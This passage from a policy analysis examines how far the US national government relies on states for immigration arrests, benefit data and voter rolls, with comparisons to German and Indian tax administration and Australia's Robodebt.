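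The elevenfold rise is strong evidence that the national government can make many arrests without a jail's help. But it overstates how much better ICE became at finding people. Blair and Hausman's street arrests include those made at immigration courts and at routine appointments in ICE's own offices, where ICE did not have to search for the people it arrested.

The rise in custodial arrests does not necessarily mean local jails became more helpful either. Under the Biden administration, ICE often chose not to collect people outside its priorities, such as those with no serious convictions. The Trump administration dropped those priorities, so ICE could take many more people from jails that were already willing to hand them over.

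ICE also changed which people it arrested. Arrests of people without criminal convictions rose 8.7 times, while arrests of people with convictions for violent crimes rose by 37 percent. This shift reduces a sheriff's leverage, because refusing to hand over a prisoner makes that prisoner harder to deport but does little to stop ICE from arresting somebody else. A government that wants a large number of arrests therefore depends less on any one jail than a government that wants specific people.

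Even so, ICE has fallen well short of the 3,000 arrests a day that White House officials demanded in May 2025. Its record month, August 2026, averaged about 1,640 a day.

Large street operations also provoked a backlash that quiet jail transfers had not. In January 2026, federal agents killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, during an enforcement campaign in Minneapolis. The administration wound the campaign down, and street arrests nationwide fell to roughly their September 2025 level. It had enough officers to continue, so at that point public anger probably limited enforcement more than staffing did.

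### States that help and states that refuse

If ICE could fully replace local help, it would make about as many arrests in states that refuse to help as in states that cooperate, after adjusting for the size of their immigrant populations. Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein (2025), in *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments*, published counts that allow a rough test. They work for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration and wants states to refuse. The table converts their counts for 21 May to 15 October 2025 into arrests per 100,000 residents. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

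| State | Policy on helping ICE | From jails and lock-ups | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Requires help | 68 | 48 | 116 |
| Florida | Requires help | 41 | 20 | 61 |
| Tennessee | Requires help | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| Massachusetts | Restricts help | 4 | 41 | 45 |
| New Jersey | Bans 287(g) agreements, but some jails let ICE in | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| New York | Restricts help | 3 | 25 | 28 |
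| Illinois | Restricts help | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Oregon | Restricts help | 1 | 12 | 14 |

Refusing to cooperate clearly reduced arrests from jails. Its effect on total arrests is harder to judge because the states differ in other ways. Texas has far more noncitizens per resident than Tennessee, so we would expect its arrest rate to be higher under any policy. States that refuse also tend to have Democratic governments, and the administration had political reasons to send agents to them. The president's border adviser, Tom Homan, promised to "flood the zone" in cities that did not cooperate.

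New Jersey and New York are a better comparison than most because they are neighbours with large immigrant populations and similar politics. ICE made 18 fewer jail arrests per 100,000 residents in New York than in New Jersey, but only about 3 more arrests elsewhere. If New Jersey is a fair guide to what would have happened in New York had its jails been more open to ICE, the agency made up for only about a fifth of the jail arrests it lost.

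Street arrests also grew at similar rates in the two states. Between the first four months of Trump's term and the following five, they rose from about 13 to 33 a day in New York and from 6 to 14 in New Jersey. This suggests that ICE was increasing street arrests in general more than it was compensating for closed jails. (Kang-Brown and Nam-Sonenstein's own growth rates are somewhat too high, because they count the 148 days of the later period as 128.)

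Stateline partly adjusted for population differences by dividing arrests by the number of noncitizens in each state, using data up to 10 March 2026. Oregon, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Washington state, which all strictly limit cooperation, had the lowest rates of jail arrests. Wyoming, West Virginia, Mississippi and Alabama had some of the highest. So did New Mexico, which has some limits on cooperation. The state's ethics commission has sued the corrections department for allegedly breaking those limits.

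Seven of the ten places with the highest street-arrest rates had cooperative policies. If ICE had simply moved its effort from jails to streets where local police did not cooperate, street-arrest rates would have been higher in places without such policies. The other three in the top ten were Maine, Minnesota and the District of Columbia. Florida ranked fortieth, level with Washington state and above Connecticut.

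Rates can mislead, however, in states with few noncitizens. West Virginia, which ranked first, had only 17,100 in 2024. A two-week operation there produced more than 650 arrests, according to GBH's *Little used ICE agreements with local police have exploded under Trump* (2026), and those alone would come to about 380 per 10,000 noncitizens. The arrest records also have gaps. About 15 percent list no state, and ICE once flew 131 people arrested around Chicago to Texas before processing them.

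Few states refuse all cooperation with ICE. The New York Times reviewed 18 states that the administration had singled out and found that all of them help ICE with people who have committed serious crimes. California's prison system has transferred nearly 13,000 people to ICE since 2019. The comparisons between states therefore measure the effect of partial refusal. In 17 of the 18 states, monthly custodial arrests rose sharply in Trump's second term, and in 12 they more than doubled. A state that honoured no requests might limit arrests more, but most governors would not want to defend releasing someone convicted of murder.

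### Software for finding people

When a jail refuses to hand someone over, ICE has to find the person after release. Its best-known tool for this is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), built by the data company Palantir. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* reports that the tool shows officers a map of people they might deport, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to choose areas where it expects to find many such people. Palantir also has a $30 million contract, running to 2027, for ImmigrationOS, a broader platform that is supposed to track immigrants' movements.

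ELITE mostly combines databases. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes a narrower role for generative AI, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants that different agencies write in different formats. Officers used to do this by hand. AI is good at such work and could save them considerable time across thousands of files.

An officer with a high-scoring address still does not know whether the person is at home, or whether someone walking down the street is the person in the file. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that sending officers into a neighbourhood based on such scores raises legal questions about warrants and probable cause. It is also hard to say how well the tool works. Bove (2026) reports in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* that neither Palantir nor DHS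 answered questions about how ICE uses it.

Some of ELITE's addresses come from Medicaid records held by the national health department. State agencies collect those addresses when people apply for Medicaid or renew their coverage. ICE can therefore use addresses collected by a state's caseworkers to find people whom that state's jails would not hand over. In 2025 ICE and the national Medicaid agency signed an agreement covering the data of nearly 80 million patients.

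More than 20 states with Democratic attorneys general sued. Judge Vince Chhabria's December 2025 ruling, described earlier, let ICE have basic details from those states' records, but only about immigrants without lawful status. This limit was difficult to apply. KFF, a health research group that Bove quotes, warned that Medicaid data may not show which immigrants are in the country unlawfully.

The national government soon broke the limit. In January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and a list of refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Chhabria paused the sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement in late May, and that in July officials admitted the Medicaid agency had accidentally sent the January file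 again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy, then found that half a dozen of its users still had the old one. ICE had also passed the file to Palantir over a workplace chat service.

An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every copy. The states argued that an agency that could not identify the records it held should not get more. The Justice Department asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a wider group of noncitizens, and he scheduled an August hearing to clarify his order.

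The dispute gives states some hope, because a court temporarily stopped the data sharing. But the states won that pause only after ICE had received the file, and an order to delete data protects people much less than never sending it. A state cannot easily avoid sending the data, because Medicaid pays for a large part of its health spending and national officials need records to run the programme.

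Medicaid data also has limits as a way of finding people. Many immigrants in the country unlawfully never appear in the records because they generally qualify only for emergency care, although some states pay for broader coverage. Others may stop seeking care or updating their addresses once they know that ICE can see the data. The data would then become less useful to ICE and to the doctors and caseworkers who collected it.

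### The return to local police

After the killings in Minneapolis, the administration relied more on local police. Trump dismissed the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised more cooperation with local officers and less public backlash. By September 2026, roughly 2,000 state and local agencies had signed agreements to make immigration stops or hand over people in jail, according to The Marshall Project's *Inside the 'Shadow Surge' Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights*. ICE made nearly 51,000 arrests that August, more than in any earlier month on record.

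The number of agreements began growing before the change of approach. FWD.us (2026), a group that campaigns for more open immigration policy, counted 135 agreements in January 2025 and 1,372 a year later. Texas and Florida have both required local agencies to take part and told state troopers to make immigration stops. Texas accounted for a quarter of the country's immigration arrests in July 2026.

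Money was the other main reason. Under immigration law, local officers may do this work at their own state's or locality's expense, and ICE used to pay only for training and computer equipment. In September 2025 it offered to cover each trained officer's full salary and benefits, along with overtime and performance bonuses. It has since promised agencies $60,000 a year for every officer it deputizes. *Force Multiplied*, a later FWD.us report (Silveira and Rose, 2026), estimated that local agencies could claim at least $2 billion for the 2026 fiscal year.

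The offer has appealed most to small places. Four in five agencies in the Task Force Model serve populations of under 50,000, and on average they have deputized about half of their officers. The sheriff of Butler County, Ohio, expected $20 million in revenue in 2026 from working with the national government. His deputies make most of the county's stops that end in ICE arrests, and other local police call them in.

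This is rerouting, and it leaves each agency with little leverage because, like Brazil's municipalities, the agency is small and comes to rely on the money. But American states can block rerouting more easily than Brazilian governors can. Of the 18 states in The New York Times' review, 15 have laws restricting such agreements, and the other three limit them through court rulings or governors' orders.

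Silveira and Rose count more than 29,000 deputized local officers, compared with 11,600 deportation officers at ICE itself. *ICE Built a Shadow Army of Local Cops* (Manríquez 2026) cites an official count of 29,300. Most of these officers still spend their days on ordinary police work, so the headcount overstates how much labor they add to immigration enforcement.

NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026) says that officers with 287(g) powers made about 47,000 immigration arrests between January 2025 and August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *ICE arrests under Trump top 602,000, DHS says, but some are skeptical* (2026) reports that DHS counted 602,000 ICE arrests in the first eighteen months of Trump's term. Some ICE officers doubt that total, but on these figures the agreements produced less than 8 percent of arrests.

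The share was much higher in some states. Deputized officers made 77 percent of immigration arrests in Wyoming in April 2026, and 60 percent in New Hampshire and nearly half in Oklahoma that June. The national figure understates how much local help contributes because it leaves out the ordinary jail transfers that ICE's own officers complete.

GBH reported in February 2026 that Florida's 287(g) agreements had produced 40,000 arrests, but other figures are lower. ICE's records show only 23,443 arrests of every kind in Florida between Trump's inauguration and mid-October 2025, and Florida and Texas together accounted for about half of 47,000 arrests in NPR's figures. GBH's number probably includes people whom police stopped or reported but ICE did not record as 287(g) arrests.

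### Whether ICE could manage without local police

The administration's return to local help has two plausible explanations. Local police may still be cheaper to use, so the national government went back to them after trying to work without them. Or ICE may already have enough money and new staff to act alone, and it pays local agencies only to expand enforcement faster.

Jail transfers are almost certainly cheap, since police have already found, arrested and jailed the person. It is less clear whether the Task Force Model saves money. Paying $60,000 for each of 29,000 officers would cost about $1.7 billion a year. That would be $30,000 per arrest if the average officer made two immigration arrests a year, or $6,000 if the average were ten. Deputized officers have made fewer than two arrests each so far, although many joined only in the summer of 2026.

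With this money, ICE may mostly be buying speed and a lower profile. Local officers already patrol the roads, while new federal agents must be hired and trained. A traffic stop in Oklahoma also attracts far less attention than masked agents in Minneapolis. Both advantages would matter even to an agency with plenty of its own staff.

There is also good evidence for the second reading. According to FWD.us' *Massive Increases to ICE Funding*, two laws passed in July 2025 and June 2026 committed $261 billion to DHS enforcement, on top of the department's ordinary budget. In the summer of 2026, arrests were higher than a year earlier in nearly every state, yet 20 states had no agency in the Task Force Model. ICE must therefore have increased its arrests in many places without deputized patrol officers. Congress has also set aside $350 million to expand enforcement in places that refuse to sign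 agreements.

In terms of the bargaining model, Congress has paid much of *k*, the cost of acting alone, and the extra staff have raised *b*, the share of the policy's value that the national government can achieve alone. A state that refuses to cooperate therefore has less leverage, but the comparison between New York and New Jersey suggests that it still has some, because it can reduce the number of arrests. It can no longer keep that number low. Arrests in New York more than doubled in 2025 despite the state's restrictions.

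The balance also depends on continued funding from Congress. ICE can spend much of the new money until the end of fiscal 2029. If its budget shrinks after that, free jail transfers would become more valuable to ICE and stipends harder to afford, so states could regain leverage without changing their own policies.

The Stateline comparison ends in March, before the new approach had much effect. A clearer test would compare street and custodial arrests in summer 2026 between states that help and states that refuse. If the refusing states had caught up, the second reading would look much stronger.

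### How much of the increase came from AI

ICE made 113,430 arrests in fiscal 2024 and 474,850 in fiscal 2026, about 4.2 times as many, according to ABC News' *ICE reports record immigration arrests, deportations since Trump White House return* (2026). CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* (2026) gives 491,000 immigration arrests for fiscal 2026, so the figure depends on what DHS includes.

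Hiring explains a large part of the rise in arrests. The number of deportation officers rose by a factor of 1.9, from about 6,000 to 11,600, while arrests per officer rose by a factor of about 2.2, from 19 a year to 41. These per-officer figures are rough, because some of the new officers worked for only part of the year and other ICE staff also make arrests. Still, if AI worked only by making each officer more productive, it could have contributed at most this increase of about 2.2 times.

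AI can explain at most part of that second factor, because several other changes would also raise arrests per officer. ICE stopped passing over people without serious convictions, arrested people who came to its offices, and got more help from local police. None of these changes needs new software. The last two also often avoid the search for an address, which is the task that ELITE makes faster. For example, a trooper who stops a speeding driver can question the driver without first finding out where they live.

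Detention space was as important as arrests, because ICE has to hold people somewhere while it arranges their removal. Blair and Hausman found that the number of beds used for people arrested inside the country rose from about 14,000 to 57,000. New and reopened large centres supplied less than a quarter of the increase. ICE mostly made fuller use of places it already had, helped by new funding and fewer border crossings.

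The administration also released far fewer people. Before 2025, ICE or an immigration judge often let someone without a conviction go home while the case continued. Among people with no conviction and no earlier removal order, the share released within 60 days fell from 35 percent to 7 percent. Many more people then gave up their cases, and voluntary departures rose 28-fold. As a result, deportations of people arrested inside the country grew fivefold, slightly more than arrests did. Changes in funding and detention rules can explain this without AI playing a part.

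ICE still needs local help with detention in many places. Kang-Brown found that in 25 states, national agencies held people only in local jails in April 2025. If a state closes its jails to ICE, ICE may have to move people farther away, which takes vehicles, guards and time. Better targeting software would make this problem worse by increasing arrests, which require more beds.

After Chhabria paused Medicaid data sharing in late May 2026, ICE set monthly arrest records in June, July and August, according to the Washington Examiner's *ICE sets new monthly record in August with most-ever illegal immigrants arrested* (2026). This suggests that the summer's increase did not depend on new Medicaid data. But ICE still had older files and other sources of addresses, and two of the states with the most arrests, Texas and Florida, had not sued over the data sharing.

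AI may help ICE more than the totals show when the agency is looking for one particular person whom a jail has released. It could shorten the search from days to minutes. Officers would still have to go to the address and make the arrest, since police robots cannot yet do so. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how often ELITE's addresses were correct and how many officer-hours an arrest took before and after ICE began using ELITE.

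## Attempts to centralize benefit and tax administration

ICE mostly wants addresses from state benefit records. A national agency checking whether a caseworker decided a food-aid claim correctly needs much more, including who lives in the household, what they earn and what the state paid them. Since May 2025 the US Department of Agriculture has been trying to get such records for everyone who has applied for food aid since the start of 2020.

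### The demand for food-aid records

WBHM's *States sue USDA over efforts to gather food stamp data* reports that food stamp records had always stayed with the states. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion to Enforce* (2026), the USDA first asked for names, dates of birth, addresses, Social Security numbers and benefit amounts, then in November 2025 also asked for income, assets and immigration status.

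Just over half of the 53 agencies that run food aid complied. The Justice Department's announcement gives the number as both 28 and 29. Complying took work even for states that did not object. Texas, for example, wanted answers to its questions first, and then eight to ten weeks to send the data.

Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued the U.S. Department of Agriculture in July 2025, and Pennsylvania's governor joined them in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Nevada, one of the states that sued, handed over its records anyway. The department threatened to withhold up to $338 million a quarter from California and up to $134 million from Illinois.

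Judge Maxine Chesney blocked those cuts in October 2025. The department then renewed its demand with new security terms, and she blocked the cuts again in February 2026. The food-aid law requires states to open their records to the department under data protocols agreed by both sides, and Chesney ruled that states don't have to open them until there is an agreement. A state may not refuse reasonable terms, but she found that the new terms would have let the department share data with bodies that the law does not allow to have it.

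The states won on narrow grounds, as Chesney rejected most of their other arguments. She accepted that the department could take copies of the records instead of just inspecting them, and that it had adequately explained why it wanted every case rather than a sample. If the department offered a stricter protocol, the states would lose their best argument.

Kansas, which was not part of that lawsuit, settled on roughly those terms. Governor Laura Kelly had refused for months to release the data, but the day after Chesney's February ruling, her office's *Governor Kelly Announces Data Protection Victory in USDA SNAP Data Request* (2026) announced that Kansas would share it. In return, the department agreed to cancel its funding penalty and not to pass the data to foreign governments. The Beacon (2026) reported that the agreement also limits how the department can use the data, and that Republicans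 accused Kelly of wasting money on a fight that ended with the state handing the data over.

### The four lawsuits of June 2026

On 15 May 2026 the department again asked Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania for records, and all four states refused. The Justice Department then sued their food-aid agencies. It filed the suits on 26 June, three days before the official announcement, according to *Feds Sue Mich., Other States For Not Sharing SNAP Records* (Berg, 2026). The suits ask the courts to order the states to hand over five years of applicant data. They cover eligibility, household and benefit records and the transactions on recipients' payment cards, according to *DOJ Sues Kentucky, Michigan and Minnesota To Compel SNAP Data Production* (Mealey's, 2026).

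A court order would put more pressure on a state than a funding threat, because a state that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court. The states asked Chesney to stop the four suits because they overlapped with her existing case. She declined in August 2026 because the food-aid law sends such enforcement cases to the federal court where the state agency is located (Mealey's, *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap*, 2026). Her decision settled only where the cases belong, so four other judges can now decide whether the states must hand over the data, and her February ruling does not bind them.

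Kentucky's attorney general sided with the national government, filing a brief that accused the governor's administration of repeatedly rebuffing "common-sense requests" and argued that a Kentucky court should hear the dispute (Commonwealth of Kentucky, 2026). In Kansas, the attorney general sued to make the governor's administration release the data, but a state judge dismissed the case in September 2025 (The Lawrence Times, *Kansas judge dismisses Kobach's lawsuit over governor's refusal*, 2025). A national executive that wants a state's cooperation can often find allies inside the state, and if those allies control the records, it may not need the governor's help.

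### Checking the states or replacing them

So far the Department of Agriculture seems to want to check the states' work rather than do it itself. The states told Chesney that the department planned to replace the current system of sample reviews by state and federal staff. The department replied that it had never suggested abolishing that system, and she agreed. The department said it wanted "a complete dataset, instead of the self-selected samples States collect".

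The Agriculture Department's other demands also leave the work with the states. In Minnesota, the department told counties to interview recipients in person. Several counties told a court that this was practically impossible, according to the Kentucky brief. When Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, said in November 2025 that every recipient would have to reapply, the applications would have gone to state and county offices. Her department later pointed to the periodic renewals that states already carry out.

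The Justice Department says the data from cooperating states reveal billions of dollars a year in overpayments and fraud. Existing samples had already shown errors on that scale. The error rate for fiscal 2024 implies roughly $10 billion a year, most of it overpayment. The full dataset also makes it possible to identify the households and county offices involved. A system for monitoring local officials needs that information. With income and household records, it could also recalculate many claims itself, but it would still lack the authority to approve them.

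Congress has also made high error rates much more expensive for states. Under a 2025 law, states with error rates of 6 percent or more must pay part of the cost of food aid from October 2027. Their share is 5 percent for error rates from 6 to 8 percent, 10 percent for rates from 8 to 10 percent, and 15 percent for higher rates. Some of the states with the worst records will start paying later.

Kentucky households receive about $88 million a month, or $1.06 billion a year. The state would owe about $106 million a year at an error rate of 9.9 percent and about $158 million at 10.1 percent, so an increase of 0.2 percentage points would cost it more than $50 million a year. Penalties this large add to the temptation, discussed earlier, to reject doubtful claims.

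The same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from half to three-quarters in October 2026, so states have strong reasons to automate food aid themselves. Some members of Congress want to let states use contractors to certify households when claims surge, but public-sector unions oppose the change. It would loosen the rule that only merit-system staff can certify households, though states would still choose the contractors.

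Courts have limited some of the penalties that make monitoring effective. In September 2026 a court ruled that the department could not fine states for missing a retroactive deadline to cut off certain legal residents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit against Trump Administration's illegal attempt* (2026). The court also found that lawful permanent residents were still eligible, so on that point the department would have been penalizing states for correct decisions. On 16 November a judge in another case ruled that 20 states could continue challenging conditions that tie food-aid money to the administration's policies on immigration, gender and diversity, as Higham reported in *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit Rules* (2026).

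The national government has meanwhile started the same dispute over cash assistance. The main programme, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, gives states, tribes and the District of Columbia more than $16 billion a year (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 the agency that oversees it announced that it could share detailed records on recipients with other bodies. Minnesota, 23 other states and the District of Columbia sued in August (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison sues Trump administration to protect Minnesota residents' personal information*, 2026).

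### National tools for checking income and work

The national government is building tools to do parts of the states' Medicaid work. They are needed mostly because of the 2025 law. From January 2027, most adults covered through the Medicaid expansion must show that each month they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours, or earn at least $580. States must check this, using existing data where they can before asking the person. They must also renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of every year.

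| Tool | What the national government does | What the state still does |
|---|---|---|
| Federal data hub, in use since 2013 | Checks Social Security numbers, citizenship and tax records for Medicaid and the insurance marketplaces | Resolves mismatches and decides the case |
| Payroll log-in tool, tested in Louisiana and Arizona | Lets applicants send pay records straight from their employer's payroll system | Decides whether the income or hours are enough |
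| Monthly immigration-status lists, since August 2025 | Names Medicaid members whose status national databases cannot confirm | Contacts them and decides whether to end coverage |
| Food-aid clearinghouse for duplicate claims | Finds people who may be receiving food aid in two states | Contacts the household and the other state, then acts |
| Medicaid duplicate-enrolment system, due by October 2029 | Compares members' Social Security numbers across states | Finds out where the person lives and ends one enrolment |

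All five tools gather information for the state, which still makes the decision. The payroll tool changes caseworkers' jobs the most, because they spend a lot of time collecting pay slips. It could also save states money, since many now buy this information from the credit bureau Equifax. None of this depends on advanced AI. It is harder to get information that no payroll firm has, such as volunteer hours, cash earnings, or whether someone is too ill to work and therefore exempt.

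Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018. More than 18,000 people lost coverage within months, although most of the people subject to the rule already worked enough or qualified for an exemption. Many had not understood the rule or had trouble reporting their hours. Better data matching would have kept some of them enrolled, which is an argument for national tools.

The immigration-status lists are less encouraging, because the first results from several states showed that very few of the people on them were ineligible. We would expect this if ineligible members are rare and the databases are often out of date. The national government produced the lists cheaply, but the states had to pay staff to work through them. With better AI, a national government could send out many more such lists, but it would need more help from the states unless it also investigated the cases itself.

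### Two ways to share tax software

Germany and India have both automated much of their tax administration, and in both countries the states still have a say in how the software works.

German state tax offices assess income tax, most of which goes to other governments. The national government and the states each get 42.5 percent, and municipalities get the rest. An attempt to build a joint software system, FISCUS, collapsed in 2005 after more than a decade of work that had cost hundreds of millions of euros. Under its successor, KONSENS, five large states divide the programming, and all sixteen now use the results instead of each writing their own software.

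Since 2017 German law has allowed a computer to issue a tax assessment with no official involved. A risk filter picks out returns for staff to check. State finance ministries set the details of the filter, but for shared taxes they need the national ministry's agreement. In 2025 the state of Hesse, rather than the national government, extended automation in Kassel, where the tax office drafted returns for some employees and pensioners from data it already held, and they only had to check the result.

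Still, there is a serious argument for centralizing the work, because the states have little reason to audit hard. A state that hires another tax auditor pays the whole salary but keeps less than half of the extra income tax, and then loses part of that through the system that evens out revenue between rich and poor states. National finance ministers pressed for a national tax administration during the constitutional reform talks of the 2000s, and the states refused. Software could strengthen the national ministry's case by showing which states let returns through too easily, but the states could still vote down a transfer in the Bundesrat.

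India's goods and services tax, which replaced many national and state taxes in July 2017, runs on a central platform under shared control. Businesses in every state register, file returns and pay through one portal, run by a company that is now half owned by the national government and half by the states. The portal compares sellers' invoices with the tax credits that buyers claim. State officers deal with 90 percent of businesses with a turnover of up to 15 million rupees, and national officers deal with the other 10 percent. Larger businesses are split equally between them.

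A state that withdrew its officers would have little leverage. Businesses would still file through the portal, national officers can act against taxpayers assigned to the state, and the state would be damaging its own revenue. Its power lies in the GST Council, which recommends tax rates and rules. The national government has one-third of the votes there and the states share two-thirds equally, and a decision needs three-quarters of the votes cast. If all 31 states and territories with a seat vote, the arithmetic is:

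National government plus 20 states = 33.3 + (20 ÷ 31) × 66.7 = 76.3 percent, so the proposal passes.

National government plus 19 states = 33.3 + (19 ÷ 31) × 66.7 = 74.2 percent, so it fails.

Twelve states can therefore block a change that the national government wants, and the national government can block a change on its own. In September 2025, the council cut many tax rates. Eight states governed by opposition parties wanted compensation for the revenue they would lose, but they were too few to block the cuts, which went ahead without compensation.

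India's states gave up much of their ability to obstruct tax collection, but they got votes and part-ownership in exchange. American states have no such arrangement for food-aid data. Under Chesney's reading of the law, each state has something a little like a veto over the terms on which the department gets the state's records. This power applies only if the state's objections are reasonable, and Congress could remove it.

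### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia is a federation too, but a national agency has long paid its unemployment and other welfare benefits. Robodebt therefore took no work away from the states, but it shows what can happen when a central agency automates a decision and no other government stands between the agency and the claimant.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year or for the period of a job. Officials had long compared the two sets of records to find people who might have been overpaid, and then asked employers for pay slips. They completed about 20,000 of these reviews a year. From 2016, the new system sent out as many as 20,000 notices a week. If a person did not supply evidence of their earnings, the system spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the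 result as what the person had actually earned.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income.

| | While working (13 fortnights) | While claiming (13 fortnights) |
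|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |

The system divides her annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 to get an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. The system therefore calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

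The method works for someone whose pay never changes. But people usually claim unemployment benefit in the part of the year when they earn least, so averaging tended to overstate their income for the fortnights when they claimed. The notices often concerned earnings from several years before, and many people no longer had their pay slips.

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. Tribunal members had ruled as early as 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and few people knew about the decisions because they were not published. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student. In 2020 it promised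 refunds and reached a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

During the American disability reviews of the 1980s, governors could tell their agencies to stop cutting off people's benefits, but Australian premiers had no agencies in a comparable role. The comparison is rough, since courts were important in both countries and the American reviews also lasted about three years. Still, a state agency that refuses to act on a bad decision can protect people immediately, while a lawsuit takes time and requires someone willing to bring it.

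State-run systems can also fail. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Its faults included spreading quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

### What better technology would fix

The most useful improvement since Robodebt has been better wage data. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and the benefits agency uses those reports to fill in claimants' income. With the real figure for each fortnight, it has no reason to average. American states' wage records are still mostly quarterly, so a national system that checked monthly food-aid claims against them would face a similar problem. Averaging might sometimes help the claimant. Someone who earned $2,000 in October and nothing in November or December would average $667 a month, and would appear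 to meet Medicaid's $580 monthly minimum in all three months. Congress has allowed averaging over six months for seasonal workers.

Today's AI could also have done the checks that the Australian officials stopped doing, such as reading a faded pay slip, writing to an employer, or noticing that someone's earnings stopped in June and asking the person why. These checks would probably have caught most of the false debts, and at a few dollars per case, they would have cost far less than the refunds.

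But officials knew of other methods when they chose averaging. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it might be unlawful. The royal commission that investigated it in 2023 described ministers and officials who wanted the savings and did not want to hear the advice. An AI system might have given the same warning, and they could have ignored that too. Even with a better model, the government would still have to decide who must prove a debt and whether payments stop while someone appeals.

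Australia has had trouble with later systems as well. In 2025 its national ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. The law had changed in 2022 to require officials to consider each person's circumstances first, but the automated process kept cancelling payments without this step.

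## Voter rolls and vote counting in the 2026 US elections

Wrongly removing a citizen from the voter roll, the list of registered voters, is harder to correct than wrongly cancelling a jobseeker's benefit, because a government can repay the benefit but cannot rerun the election for that citizen. In 2025 the Trump administration began trying to check every state's voter roll against national databases. Cheap software for this already existed, but the states held the rolls, and only state and local officials could remove anyone from them.

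### Who controls each step

| Step | Who controls it | What the national executive did in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | State election offices keep the roll, and local clerks update it | Demanded full copies of nearly every state's roll |
| Checking eligibility | State and local officials, under state and national law | Ran some states' rolls through SAVE and pressed states to remove people |
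| Issuing ballots | County, city or town offices | Made it a priority to prosecute officials who give ballots to ineligible people |
| Voting | Local offices and their poll workers | Sent monitors to some polling stations |
| Counting | Local offices, mostly using scanners | Sued to have about 20,000 California ballots set aside |
| Certifying | Local boards, then state officials | No publicly known attempt to take over |

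Local clerks do much of the daily work on voter rolls, but a 2002 law requires each state to keep all its registrations in one computerized list. A national agency that wants the records of more than 200 million voters therefore needs about fifty files instead of several thousand.

National officials also have a role after the count. Each house of Congress judges disputes over its own members' elections, and Congress counts the electoral votes for president, but the Constitution gives the president neither job.

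### Thirty-one lawsuits

An executive order of March 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to compare state voter rolls with immigration databases. It also directed the attorney general to consider withholding grants from states that would not share information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Investigations and Seizures of Voting Records* (2026). The Justice Department then asked at least 48 states and the District of Columbia for complete rolls, as the Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025) records. Most states sent either nothing or only the public version, which leaves out driver's licence and Social Security numbers. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell apart two people with the same name.

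By August 2026 the Justice Department had sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for voter data, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration has filed 31 lawsuits seeking states' voter data* (2026). By 10 November, courts had dismissed 28 of the 31 cases, and the department had settled with Oklahoma. Childers (2026) reports in *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade* that the other two cases, against Hawaii and Idaho, were waiting for an appeals court's decision. No court had ordered a state to hand over its full roll.

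The administration argues that only citizens may vote in national elections, and that the attorney general can sue states that do not keep accurate rolls. That duty is hard to enforce without seeing the rolls. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said in its request for a rehearing of the Michigan case that it wanted to protect public confidence in elections and investigate whether Michigan was complying with the law. Noncitizens do sometimes register. In the weeks around the 2026 election, prosecutors in California arrested more than 30 people accused of doing so, though the available data suggest that voting by noncitizens is extremely rare.

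The states replied that they already check their rolls, and that handing over every voter's personal details would endanger voters' privacy. *Sharing the Facts About Federal Efforts to Compile State Voter Data*, published by the States United Democracy Center, which supports the states in these disputes, adds that the national citizenship data can be out of date. The states also doubted that any law entitled the department to the full rolls. The National Voter Registration Act, one of the main laws the department cited, requires states to make a reasonable effort to remove people who have died or moved, but that requirement does not mention citizenship.

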